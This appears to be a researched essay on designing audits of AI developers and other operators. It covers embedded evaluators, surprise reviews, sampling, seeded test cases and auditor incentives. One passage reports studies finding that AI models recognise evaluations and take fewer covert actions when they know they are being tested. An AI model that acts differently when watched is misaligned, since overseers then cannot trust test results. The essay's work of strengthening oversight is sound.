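One visit in five years could be enough to catch another company like PIP. A company that uses the wrong silicone nearly every day has an f close to zero, so almost any surprise visit will find the fraud if the auditor tests the silicone. If a safeguard fails one day in ten, a single surprise visit has only a 10 percent chance of catching the failure. AI oversight can fail in either way. A developer may never have connected its monitor to some of its models, or its engineers may stop reading flags carefully in busy weeks. A rare surprise visit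 is much more likely to find the missing connection than the careless reading.

### Visits after an event

The French regulator discovered the PIP fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after reports that an unusually high number of implants had ruptured. Inspecting in response to an event can send inspectors where they are most needed, but by the time of this inspection, hundreds of thousands of women already had the implants.

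AI auditors could use earlier warnings to decide when to inspect. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists events that might justify a new review of an AI developer, including a large increase in a model's abilities, a change in its models' tools or permissions, a change in how the company monitors them, and a serious incident. The developer and the auditor would agree on the list beforehand.

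Many of the events on this list are visible only inside the company, unlike ruptured implants, which surgeons could see. The auditor therefore depends on the developer to report them promptly, and the two may disagree about whether a change was big enough to count. A precise trigger, such as any change to the list of models that the monitor covers, leaves less room for argument than "a material change in risk".

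Evaluators have most commonly inspected when a new model is released, which is often too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a developer may use a model internally long before its public release, and that some of the most severe risks may arise during that time.

A developer can also invite evaluators whenever it likes, without committing to invite them again. METR's three-week review at Anthropic in March 2026 was one such one-off arrangement. Charnock and colleagues consider this a good way to try new methods and build trust, but warn that developers may be more willing to invite evaluators when they expect a favourable result.

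### Evaluators inside an AI developer

Evaluators in an embedded assessment usually work in the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three ways of deciding how long they stay.

A fixed period is easy to budget for, but nobody knows how long the work will take until it has begun. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 investigating an incident involving its models, but they needed six. A firm deadline can also discourage evaluators from following up on unexpected findings.

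Evaluators can instead stay until they have met agreed criteria, such as completing a set of tests or answering each question with a given level of confidence. This suits complicated systems better, but the cost is harder to predict. The developer and the evaluators may also disagree about when there is enough evidence, so they may want to agree on a maximum length for the stay.

Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, because evaluators who stay can follow changes to models, tools and monitoring and check whether repairs last. They also don't have to renegotiate access or relearn the company's systems for every visit. The main drawback is staffing, since few organisations are qualified to do this work and a continuous assessment keeps their staff occupied. The paper recommends detailed public reports at least every three months. Where a continuous presence isn't yet possible,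 it suggests regular reviews of flexible length, with extra ones after major events.

Frequent checking can be cheaper than it sounds because set-up costs don't rise with the number of checks. Zou cites 1993 EPA figures in which an air monitoring station cost about $21,000 a year if it sampled one day in six and $41,000 if it sampled every day, so six times as many samples cost only about twice as much. Evaluators' salaries will rise more steeply with the number of checks, but much of the vetting and legal work has to be done only once.

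### Surprise reviews at an AI developer

Charnock and colleagues see three benefits in unannounced reviews. Evaluators are more likely to see normal conditions, they can check whether the findings of a scheduled review still hold, and the developer has a reason to keep up good practice all the time. Inspectors already make surprise visits to food and drug factories and to sites covered by international nuclear safeguards. An AI developer would know that a spot check might come within an agreed period, but not when.

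The paper also gives several objections to surprise reviews. A developer may need time to vet the evaluators, prepare laptops for them and arrange supervision and interviews. Staff would have to drop other work, and the company might have to pause or change a large training run. Developers may therefore not agree to surprise reviews voluntarily. Such reviews would also add little where what is being examined is hard to stage.

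To vet inspectors, an AI developer needs to know who will come but doesn't need to know when. The International Atomic Energy Agency can make unannounced inspections even though countries must consent to the individual inspectors it assigns to them. An AI developer could likewise vet a team in January, keep laptops ready for it in a locked room and leave the inspection date open for the rest of the year.

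How much a visit disrupts depends on what the evaluators ask for. Stopping a training run might be expensive, but an evaluator can review last night's flags and ask the engineer on duty why he closed them while training continues. Staff can quickly improve how they handle flags when they know an evaluator is coming. Model versions saved months ago are much harder to stage for a visit, so evaluators lose little by scheduling those tests in advance.

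The objection that developers may refuse unannounced checks is harder to answer while assessments remain voluntary. Keeping evaluators on site continuously would partly solve this. Once they have desks and passes, they can check the flag queue at a random hour each week without anyone arranging a visit.

### The commitments of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access". The team would have desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

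According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced in October that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

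OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

| Host | Evaluators | Announced or carried out | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One person from METR | March 2026 | Three weeks |
| OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research | July and August 2026 | Six days |
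| Anthropic | Six people from METR | October 2026 | Ongoing |
| OpenAI | Six people from Apollo Research | November 2026 | Four months |
| OpenAI | Transluce | November 2026, to start in early December | Six weeks |

The OpenAI pilots are more limited than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves Transluce's staff in advance and decides whether to grant requests for further access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

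According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee the company has not already approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

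In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but argues that they do not fulfil Altman's pledge. Early reports from the pilots suggest the same. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale researchers think the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

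The Transluce and Apollo pilots are timed like surveys announced well in advance. Transluce published its plans on 13 November, so OpenAI had at least two weeks to prepare. The notice may have little effect on the results, because Transluce will mostly examine models, OpenAI's tests of them and transcripts from earlier training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes questions mainly about how models behave. The same notice would matter much more in an assessment of how carefully engineers read flags.

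### Inspectors who stay

An evaluator who shares an office with the people she assesses may come to like them, or hope to work for them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is already too close to Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges adds that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has.

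METR has publicly disagreed with its host at least once. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on a separate assessment with extensive access, agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This is some evidence of independence, though any effect of sharing an office would take longer to appear.

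Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors is useful because banks, like nuclear plants, have hosted inspectors for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Both industries have secrets at least as sensitive as an AI developer's, so security concerns alone can't rule out a permanent presence. One way to limit the cost is to station people only where a failure would do the most damage, as the OCC does with its asset threshold.

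Regulators have rules to keep inspectors from growing too close to the organizations they inspect. Certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job with a bank they supervised, and the NRC moves its resident inspectors between plants. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI evaluators, or regular checks of their findings by colleagues who do not work at the developer. Rotation is difficult because each newcomer has to learn the company's systems and few people are qualified.

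Even with such protections, resident inspectors have missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid to its inner lining. The leak had gone on for years while NRC inspectors were at the plant. At Wells Fargo, a bank with resident OCC examiners, employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In 2017 the OCC's own review found that its examiners had known of about 700 whistleblower complaints in 2010 and had not followed them up properly.

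In both cases, being there every day was not enough, and the Wells Fargo examiners already had the information they needed. Neither case proves that inspectors had grown too friendly, since they may have been busy or looking at something else. A bank or a nuclear plant also can't send government inspectors away for asking questions it dislikes, as a company can with evaluators it invited.

Employees can also hide things from a permanent inspector. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels that evaluators can't see. Giving evaluators access to Slack would not prevent this, because engineers can still talk over lunch. Evaluators can protect themselves by comparing what people tell them with incident records and their own tests. Staff might eventually forget about an evaluator who sat nearby every day, but the hand hygiene studies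 can't show whether this happens, because their observers came and went.

An auditor needs to check different things on different schedules. Brundage and colleagues propose in-depth reviews at regular intervals for things that change slowly (such as a company's safety culture), extra reviews after major changes or incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of what changes fastest. They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. If an auditor found in March that engineers read every flag carefully, and in April the company doubled the number of models each engineer watches, the March finding would lapse.

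## What evidence to take

An auditor who chooses a good day to visit can still learn little if the operator picks the cases, briefs the staff and arranges the demonstration. She can get evidence that is much harder for the operator to stage by drawing her own sample of old records, placing known errors among real cases, talking privately to reviewers, and comparing what the operator shows her with what ordinary users get.

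### Old records and independent counts

Suppose that in June an auditor tells the hospital with the sepsis tool that she is coming. She asks for every recommendation the tool made from January to March, when nobody there knew of the audit, and uses her own computer to pick cases at random from that list. For each case, she checks whether the physician opened the chart, how long the review took, what the physician decided and whether anyone answered a request for help. The sample covers nights, holidays and understaffed weeks in proportion to the cases they produced.

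Sampling from the list can't reveal a case that is missing from it. Auditors of company accounts have long had the same problem. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, states in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To look for sales that a company left out of its books, an auditor can start from the shipping documents and check that each shipment has a recorded sale.

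At the hospital, the auditor should likewise start from the server's record of recommendations, not the physicians' review log. Suppose the server produced 1,000 recommendations and the log contains 940 reviews. If nobody reviewed the other 60, the failure rate is at least 6 percent, even if a random sample of the 940 shows no failures.

If the hospital can't find the record for a case the auditor selected, she shouldn't substitute another case, because the hospital could then lose its worst records without penalty. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should consider whether their conclusion would change if they counted the missing item as wrong, and what the reason for its absence implies about the company's honesty.

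Another PCAOB standard, *AS 1105*, requires auditors to test either the accuracy and completeness of information from the company or the company's controls over it. Professional auditors often do too little of this testing. When the board's inspectors find a fault in an audit, they first send the firm a comment form. About 17 percent of the forms from the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles described too little testing of the accuracy and completeness of such data, according to the PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024).

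The best independent count is one that somebody keeps for another purpose. An AI developer has to track how much computing each model run uses, and an auditor can compare those records with the runs the monitoring program recorded. This comparison could have exposed the gap at OpenAI, where the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning runs. A hospital's payroll can show whether the reviewer named in the log was at work. If the log shows a physician accepting recommendations on a night when she was on leave, colleagues are probably sharing her login.

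American nursing homes show how much an independent count can differ from self-reported figures. McKnight's reports that staffing numbers fell by an average of 12 percent when payroll data replaced the homes' own figures. The older figures covered only a short period around the annual inspection. Grabowski told VUMC that staffing was abnormally high during that period and that the payroll data showed it returning to normal after the inspectors left.

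Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, measured that rise. They used payroll data from nearly every American nursing home and compared days around an inspection with other days at the same home, in the same month and on the same day of the week. On the peak day, a home's nurses together worked 10.2 hours more than usual and its nurse assistants 6.6 hours more. Admissions fell by as much as 9 percent. Homes also sent more patients away temporarily, mostly to hospitals, and took them back within two weeks. Staffing returned to its usual level or slightly below it on the day after the inspection ended. Chen and Dillender could not tell how much of the response came before the inspectors arrived, because the data had no reliable start dates for inspections.

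The inspections were still informative. Patients who went to homes with above-median ratings were 0.8 percentage points less likely to die within 90 days, after the researchers allowed for how patients choose homes. The link was stronger among homes that added fewer staff for the inspection. Staging therefore seems to have made most homes look better than they were while partly preserving their ranking. Families can get some help from the ratings when comparing two homes, but a regulator can't use them to determine whether either has enough nurses.

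An operator may still be able to alter its own logs. To make this harder, it could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of that day's log every night. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The outside body never sees the patients' data, but the auditor can later recalculate the codes to check whether anyone has altered a log. Fingerprints can't detect entries that were false when staff made them, so the auditor still has to compare the log with pharmacy orders or other records.

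### How many cases to draw

The arithmetic is the same as for surprise visits. If a share q of reviews are faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen reviews are all sound is (1 − q)^n. To keep this to 5 percent or less, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

For a failure rate of 5 percent, the right-hand side is 58.4, so she needs 59 cases. For a failure rate of 1 percent she needs 299, but reading 299 records takes far less work than making 299 visits.

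If a sample of n cases contains no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, since ln(0.05) is about −3. That limit is about 5 percent for a sample of 59 and 1 percent for a sample of 300. If the tool makes 1,000 recommendations a year, a hospital could have almost 50 careless reviews in that year and still show no failures in a sample of 59.

The right limit depends on what else the auditor knows. For company accounts, the PCAOB suggests that an auditor who relies on the sample alone might tolerate a failure rate of 5 percent or less, while one who also questions staff or watches them work might tolerate 10 percent or more. The board had invoices and approvals in mind, so a hospital might reasonably set a lower limit for a tool that recommends treatment for a deadly condition.

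Good operators will often fail a test that allows no faults. If only 1 percent of reviews are faulty, a sample of 59 still has a 45 percent chance of containing at least one faulty review. An auditor willing to accept one fault can draw 93 cases instead and still conclude that the rate is below 5 percent. She has to choose between the two rules before she draws the sample. If she draws 59, finds a fault and then draws another 34 to give the operator a second chance, the chance of passing an operator with a 5 percent fault rate rises from just under 5 percent to about 7.5 percent.

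These formulas also assume that the cases are independent of each other. Cases from one team tend to be alike, because colleagues share a manager, a workload and habits. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases from each team. The correlation ρ is 0 if cases from one team are no more alike than cases from different teams, and 1 if every case in a team turns out the same way. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative about the whole organisation.

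In the Danish trial, where ρ was 0.11, the design effect was about 78, so the roughly 700 ratings from each hospital told the researchers about as much as nine independent ones. With the same correlation, an auditor who reads 60 cases would get the following:

| How the 60 cases are spread | Design effect | Equivalent independent cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from each of 60 teams | 1.00 | 60 |
| 2 from each of 30 teams | 1.11 | 54 |
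| 10 from each of 6 teams | 1.99 | 30 |
| 60 from 1 team | 7.49 | 8 |

An operator that steers the auditor towards its best team can give her a large sample but very little information about the other teams. She can prevent this by drawing from the full list and taking a few cases from each team. If she takes ten from each, she needs about 118 clean cases, not 59, to conclude that the failure rate is below 5 percent. She should also spread the cases across shifts and individual reviewers, because cases from the same shift or reviewer can be just as similar.

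### Seeded cases and airport screening

Records can show that a physician opened the chart, but not whether she would have noticed a mistake. Real mistakes are rare, and specialists have to find them before anyone can count how many the physicians missed. The auditor already knows the right answer to a seeded case, which is a case with a known error placed among real ones.

Airports have used this method for years. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener has to report it, and afterwards learns whether the threat was real or projected. Projection gives screeners practice with things they would otherwise almost never see, and lets the airport measure their hit rate, the share of projected threats they report. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners with low hit rates, who can't return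 to work until they pass a test.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where the hit rate was 88 percent. They had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged 34 percent unrealistic, either because the object looked wrongly placed (passing through the heel of a shoe, for example) or because they thought no terrorist would hide it there. They judged 65 percent unrealistic when the threat was projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8 percent when it was projected into a bag.

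Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners would detect real threats. The screeners were taught about such flaws for an hour before rating the images, so they may have noticed more of them than they would at work. When asked only for a general impression, they called 14 percent of the images artificial. The hit rate is still useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on projected threats also tend to do well in certification tests.

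Covert tests are more realistic, because a person tries to carry a forbidden object through the checkpoint. In 2015, ABC News reported that screeners in the United States had failed 95 percent of undercover tests, according to Good Morning America. In 2017, a source told the network that screeners had failed roughly 80 percent of a new round. The testers that year were secretaries and administrative workers rather than security experts, according to Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests*.

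These rates came from leaks, since the official results are classified. The government blamed equipment and procedures as well as people, so the rates don't measure screeners alone. They also can't be compared directly with the European hit rate, because the airports and tasks were different. But a manager who knew only that screeners found 88 percent of projected threats could easily have been too confident about the whole checkpoint.

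Spending money did not necessarily help either. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) spent $540 million on equipment for screening checked baggage and $11 million on training after a critical report in 2009, according to testimony by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2019). When the inspector general tested the screening again, it was no better.

### How staff recognise a test

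The TSA also runs its own covert tests. In 2015 a contractor repeated tests that airport staff had carried out, and screeners did worse. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Aviation Security* that the TSA concluded its earlier pass rates were probably too high.

The agency then began sending teams from headquarters to repeat some of the local tests. GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* compared the two sets of results over three six-month periods. The results were close for checked baggage. At checkpoints, screeners caught fewer threats when headquarters teams did the testing, and the gap exceeded the TSA's limit in every period.

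The auditors saw some likely reasons why the results were wrong, none of which required anyone to cheat. At one airport, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag.

Another TSA office, which looks for weaknesses in the whole screening system, takes better precautions. It picks airports at random and doesn't send testers back to the same one within a set period. Because news of a test spreads quickly, it tells the airport's security director just before starting, tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round. It also discards results from screeners who have already faced the same object.

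An AI auditor could copy most of this. At the sepsis hospital, she should write the false recommendations herself, base them on mistakes the tool has really made, and release them to several wards at the same time. A test patient called "John Test", or one whose blood pressure is always a round number, would give the test away as the familiar bag did. To check for such clues, she can mix the planted cases with real ones and ask physicians from another hospital to pick out the planted ones. If they do better than chance, she should revise the planted cases.

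It also matters which errors a hospital seeds. The TSA's 2016 risk assessment listed 20 possible attacks through the express lanes for trusted passengers, yet only one of the 30 scenarios its local programme used in 2017 tested those lanes. A hospital could make the same mistake by seeding only obvious errors, such as an impossible dose, when the tool's dangerous errors look plausible.

### Scoring seeded cases

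Suppose the auditor places 50 wrong recommendations in the physicians' queue over three months and the physicians catch 31. The catch rate is 62 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 48 to 74 percent). If the tool makes 40 real mistakes a year and physicians catch those at the same rate, about 15 will get through, though the number could be from 10 to 21. She could not have made this estimate from an override rate alone. She would need to place about 360 wrong recommendations to narrow the interval to 5 points either side.

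She also needs to know how often the physicians change correct recommendations. A physician who rejects every recommendation will catch all 50 seeds but will also deprive many patients of treatment they need.

A low catch rate doesn't show what caused the failures. TSA testers had to attribute each failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or a failure to take the procedure seriously. GAO found that testers from headquarters often chose a cause only by ruling out the other two. The hospital's software would give the auditor more evidence, because it would show whether physicians opened the chart. If they missed most of the 19 seeds without opening it, they need more time or a stricter rule. If they read the chart and still agreed, they may need training or clearer information on the screen.

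Errors planted only during an audit measure how physicians behave during an audit. Airports partly avoid this problem by inserting fake threats into X-ray images throughout the year, so screeners always have some reason to look. A hospital that planted errors year-round would measure ordinary review, but would probably also improve it, so the result would apply only while the planting continued.

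In a hospital, a false recommendation seeded for a real patient could lead a physician to give the wrong drug. Even a fictitious patient takes attention away from real ones, and 50 seeds at four minutes each would use more than three hours of physicians' time. It is safest to invent the patient, have the software block any order before it reaches the pharmacy, and tell the physician at once that the case was a test. The hospital should suspend seeding when the department is overloaded, although the auditor then can't measure review during the hours when it is probably worst. At an AI company, a false flag could lead an engineer to stop a valuable training run or wake a manager at night, so somebody with authority to call off the response has to know about the test.

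Judging individuals by these results can also be unfair. A physician who catches 80 percent of errors on average has about a one in four chance of missing at least two out of five. An operator that disciplines people for such results will punish some of them for bad luck, and staff will start warning each other about tests. The operator would do better to tell everyone in advance that seeded cases exist, use the results to judge the whole system, and offer training to people who do badly over a long series.

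### Private interviews

Some failures are not logged and would not show up in a seeded case. An engineer may know that nobody answers escalations after 6 p.m., or that his manager complains whenever someone halts a model. An auditor will probably learn these things only if the engineer tells her.

The auditor should choose whom to interview from the payroll or the duty roster, not from a list managers have drawn up, and should meet each person alone. Specific questions work better than general ones, because anyone asked how the team handles flags can recite the policy. If she asks a reviewer about the last flag he closed without reading the full record, or shows him one he closed in four seconds in February, he has to describe what happened. Former employees can be especially useful, since they have less to lose.

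Operators can coach staff. For *Suppliers' Compliance with MNCs' Codes of Conduct* (2007), Niklas Egels-Zandén interviewed workers at nine Chinese toy suppliers unofficially and without notice. All nine broke some of their Western customers' rules, and they had deceived the customers' inspectors, including by telling workers what to say. An auditor who hears the same phrases from several engineers has some reason to suspect coaching, though shared training can also produce the same wording. Coaching doesn't change the records, so she can compare the engineers' accounts with them.

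People also keep quiet without being told to. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85 percent said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. Fear of seeming negative or damaging a relationship can be enough to keep someone quiet. An engineer who owns shares in his company, or who expects to work in a small industry for the next 20 years, has more reasons to be careful.

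Confidentiality is hard to maintain in a small team. If the auditor interviews one of three night engineers and then reports that nobody answers escalations at night, the manager can guess who said so. The auditor should interview all three and report the problem only after finding support for it in the records.

For larger groups, the auditor can use randomised response. She might ask each engineer whether he has closed a flag without reading it in the past month. He tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" doesn't show that he has done it, but the auditor knows that the coin forced about half the answers. If 60 out of 100 engineers say "yes", she can estimate that 20 percent have done it. The coin toss makes the estimate much less precise. Even with 100 engineers, the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 39 percent, so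 the method is of little use in a team of ten.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators inside an AI developer have access to meetings, messaging channels and incident reports as well as interviews. They also say a developer should give evaluators whatever they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell them the reason. Few evaluators have terms like these. OpenAI, for example, limits whom Apollo's evaluators may speak to, which gives managers a good idea of who said what.

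Auditors should give more weight to an engineer's admission that he skips checks than to his assurance that everything is fine. The admission is probably true, because it can only harm him. The assurance may be true, but he may also have been coached or be afraid, so a series of reassuring interviews should raise an auditor's confidence only slightly.

### Protected reporting

Auditors choose when to hold interviews, but staff may notice a problem at any time. They need somewhere to report it and some assurance that they won't suffer for doing so. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee said they were fired, quit under pressure or were given significantly different duties.

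American aviation has a system that AI companies could imitate. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before it shares what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An engineer who has been closing flags unread could use a similar system to say so without risking his job.

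Reports have to reach someone who can act on them and is not their subject. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators take serious concerns to the developer's board or another oversight body, and to the government if that fails. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. A team that sends none may have no problems or may not trust the system, and a sudden rise may only mean that people have started to trust it.

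### What auditors get and what users get

An operator can also give the auditor a better product than everyone else gets, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. American regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where a car ran on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected a test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, then switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

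Repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed Volkswagen's deception. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. Their results, published in 2014, showed that a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had threatened to withhold approval of its next diesel models.

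Online platforms could deceive auditors in a similar way. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) considers a company that must let auditors query its decision system through a special interface. The company can connect that interface to a fair system while its customers get a biased one, a practice called fairwashing. An auditor who sees only the interface cannot detect this if the answers are consistent with each other.

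Their remedy is a second source that the company doesn't control, such as the public website. The auditor sends some of her cases through both and counts the mismatches. Some mismatches may occur even when the company is honest. A recruitment website might not ask for an applicant's sex, for example, so the auditor has to guess it from the first name. She works out how many mismatches such errors would normally cause, and suspects manipulation only if she finds significantly more.

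Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this on a simulated system that gave women favourable decisions at 24 percent of the rate for men. The rule of thumb they used requires at least 80 percent. If the simulated company turned about a third of women's rejections into acceptances, it could pass an audit that relied on the interface alone. An auditor who checked 127 of her 750 queries against the second source had a 70 percent chance of catching the changes, and one who checked about 340 was almost certain to catch them.

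The paper's exact figures may be unreliable. Its general formula for how much manipulation goes unnoticed gives a negative number for any possible acceptance rate, and its formula for the chance of detection gives near certainty for the case where the paper reports 70 percent. The argument for a second source does not depend on either formula.

The paper also shows how a company could defeat the check. The auditor has to measure the rate of honest mismatches herself, because the company could give her a figure high enough to cover its manipulation. The company could also recognise her visits to the public website and show her the fair version there too, so she should use ordinary accounts and connections that don't identify her.

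Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections, and similar ones at Meta. A mismatch alone doesn't prove deceit, since interfaces can be faulty or out of date.

For the sepsis tool, the auditor can compare the supplier's demonstration with a workstation on the ward. The demonstration might force the physician to open the chart, a setting the hospital may have turned off. At an AI developer, she can compare the model and filters that evaluators receive with those that customers or the company's own engineers use. Developers update models often and may serve different versions to different users, so she should record the version each time. Many models also give different answers to the same question, so she has to compare the overall pattern across many answers.

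An AI model may recognise a test even if nobody has programmed it to, a difficulty that inspectors testing Volkswagen's cars did not have. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models have become more likely to tell tests from real use.

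Recognising a test matters if it changes what a model does. In research published in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested. The developer in our example could therefore get a flattering test result without intending to. If the company has recorded everything the model does in its ordinary work, an auditor can compare a random sample of those actions with the model's behaviour in tests.

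## Who checks the auditor

An auditor who arrives without warning and draws her own sample can still pass a bad operator. She can skim the records, accept a weak explanation or grade a serious fault as a minor one. She has a reason to if the operator chose her, pays her and can hire somebody else next year. The operator usually wants to pass, and some auditors also sell advice on passing.

Credit ratings show how being paid by the company under review can affect judgement without any bribery. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research on two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

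### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and her co-authors worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test what happens when auditors' incentives change. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Many hire a private auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the plant and the regulator.

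The scheme had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants in the old system that disclosed a price paid 24,000 rupees on average. Proper measurements would have cost more than that at most plants, so auditors were presumably making up some of the readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed them.

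The experiment lasted two years and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. According to 3ie, which helped to fund the research, 233 plants entered a new system and the rest stayed in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
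- An independent agency repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage, but these "backchecks" were unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the backchecks showed them to be.

Towards the end of the study, the researchers also ran unannounced backchecks at a random sample of plants in the old system. At these plants, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have attracted attention. On average, auditors' readings were 0.30 standard deviations below the backchecks (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary).

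The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. It also closed 50 to 70 percent of the average gap between auditors' readings and the backchecks. Some auditors worked in both systems at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each of these auditors' reports across the two systems. The new system therefore did not work simply by bringing in more honest people.

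In a separate survey about six months after the last audit visit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most. They had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Under random assignment, a plant could no longer dismiss an auditor for a bad report. The higher fee may have made auditors more afraid of losing their certificates, and the backchecks made lying easier to detect. Non-experimental evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy had a benefit of its own. Duflo and her co-authors also cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance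 of an audit was fairly high. Paying auditors more without re-checking their work may therefore achieve little.

The old system in Gujarat was unusually bad, and auditors who already report fairly honestly have less room to improve. A second team can also measure pollution again, whereas two honest auditors may disagree about whether an engineer reviewed a flag carefully enough.

### Second surveys of accredited hospitals

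American hospital accreditation has a form of backcheck called a validation survey. State surveyors carry out a full survey of an accredited hospital within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor found. Since 1972, Congress has required the agency that runs Medicare to check the Joint Commission's hospital surveys, and the requirement now covers all approved accreditors.

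CMS then looks at the serious deficiencies that the state found, meaning those that substantially limit a hospital's ability to provide adequate care or that harm patients' health and safety. From these it calculates a disparity rate:

disparity rate = validation surveys in which the accreditor missed a serious deficiency ÷ all validation surveys

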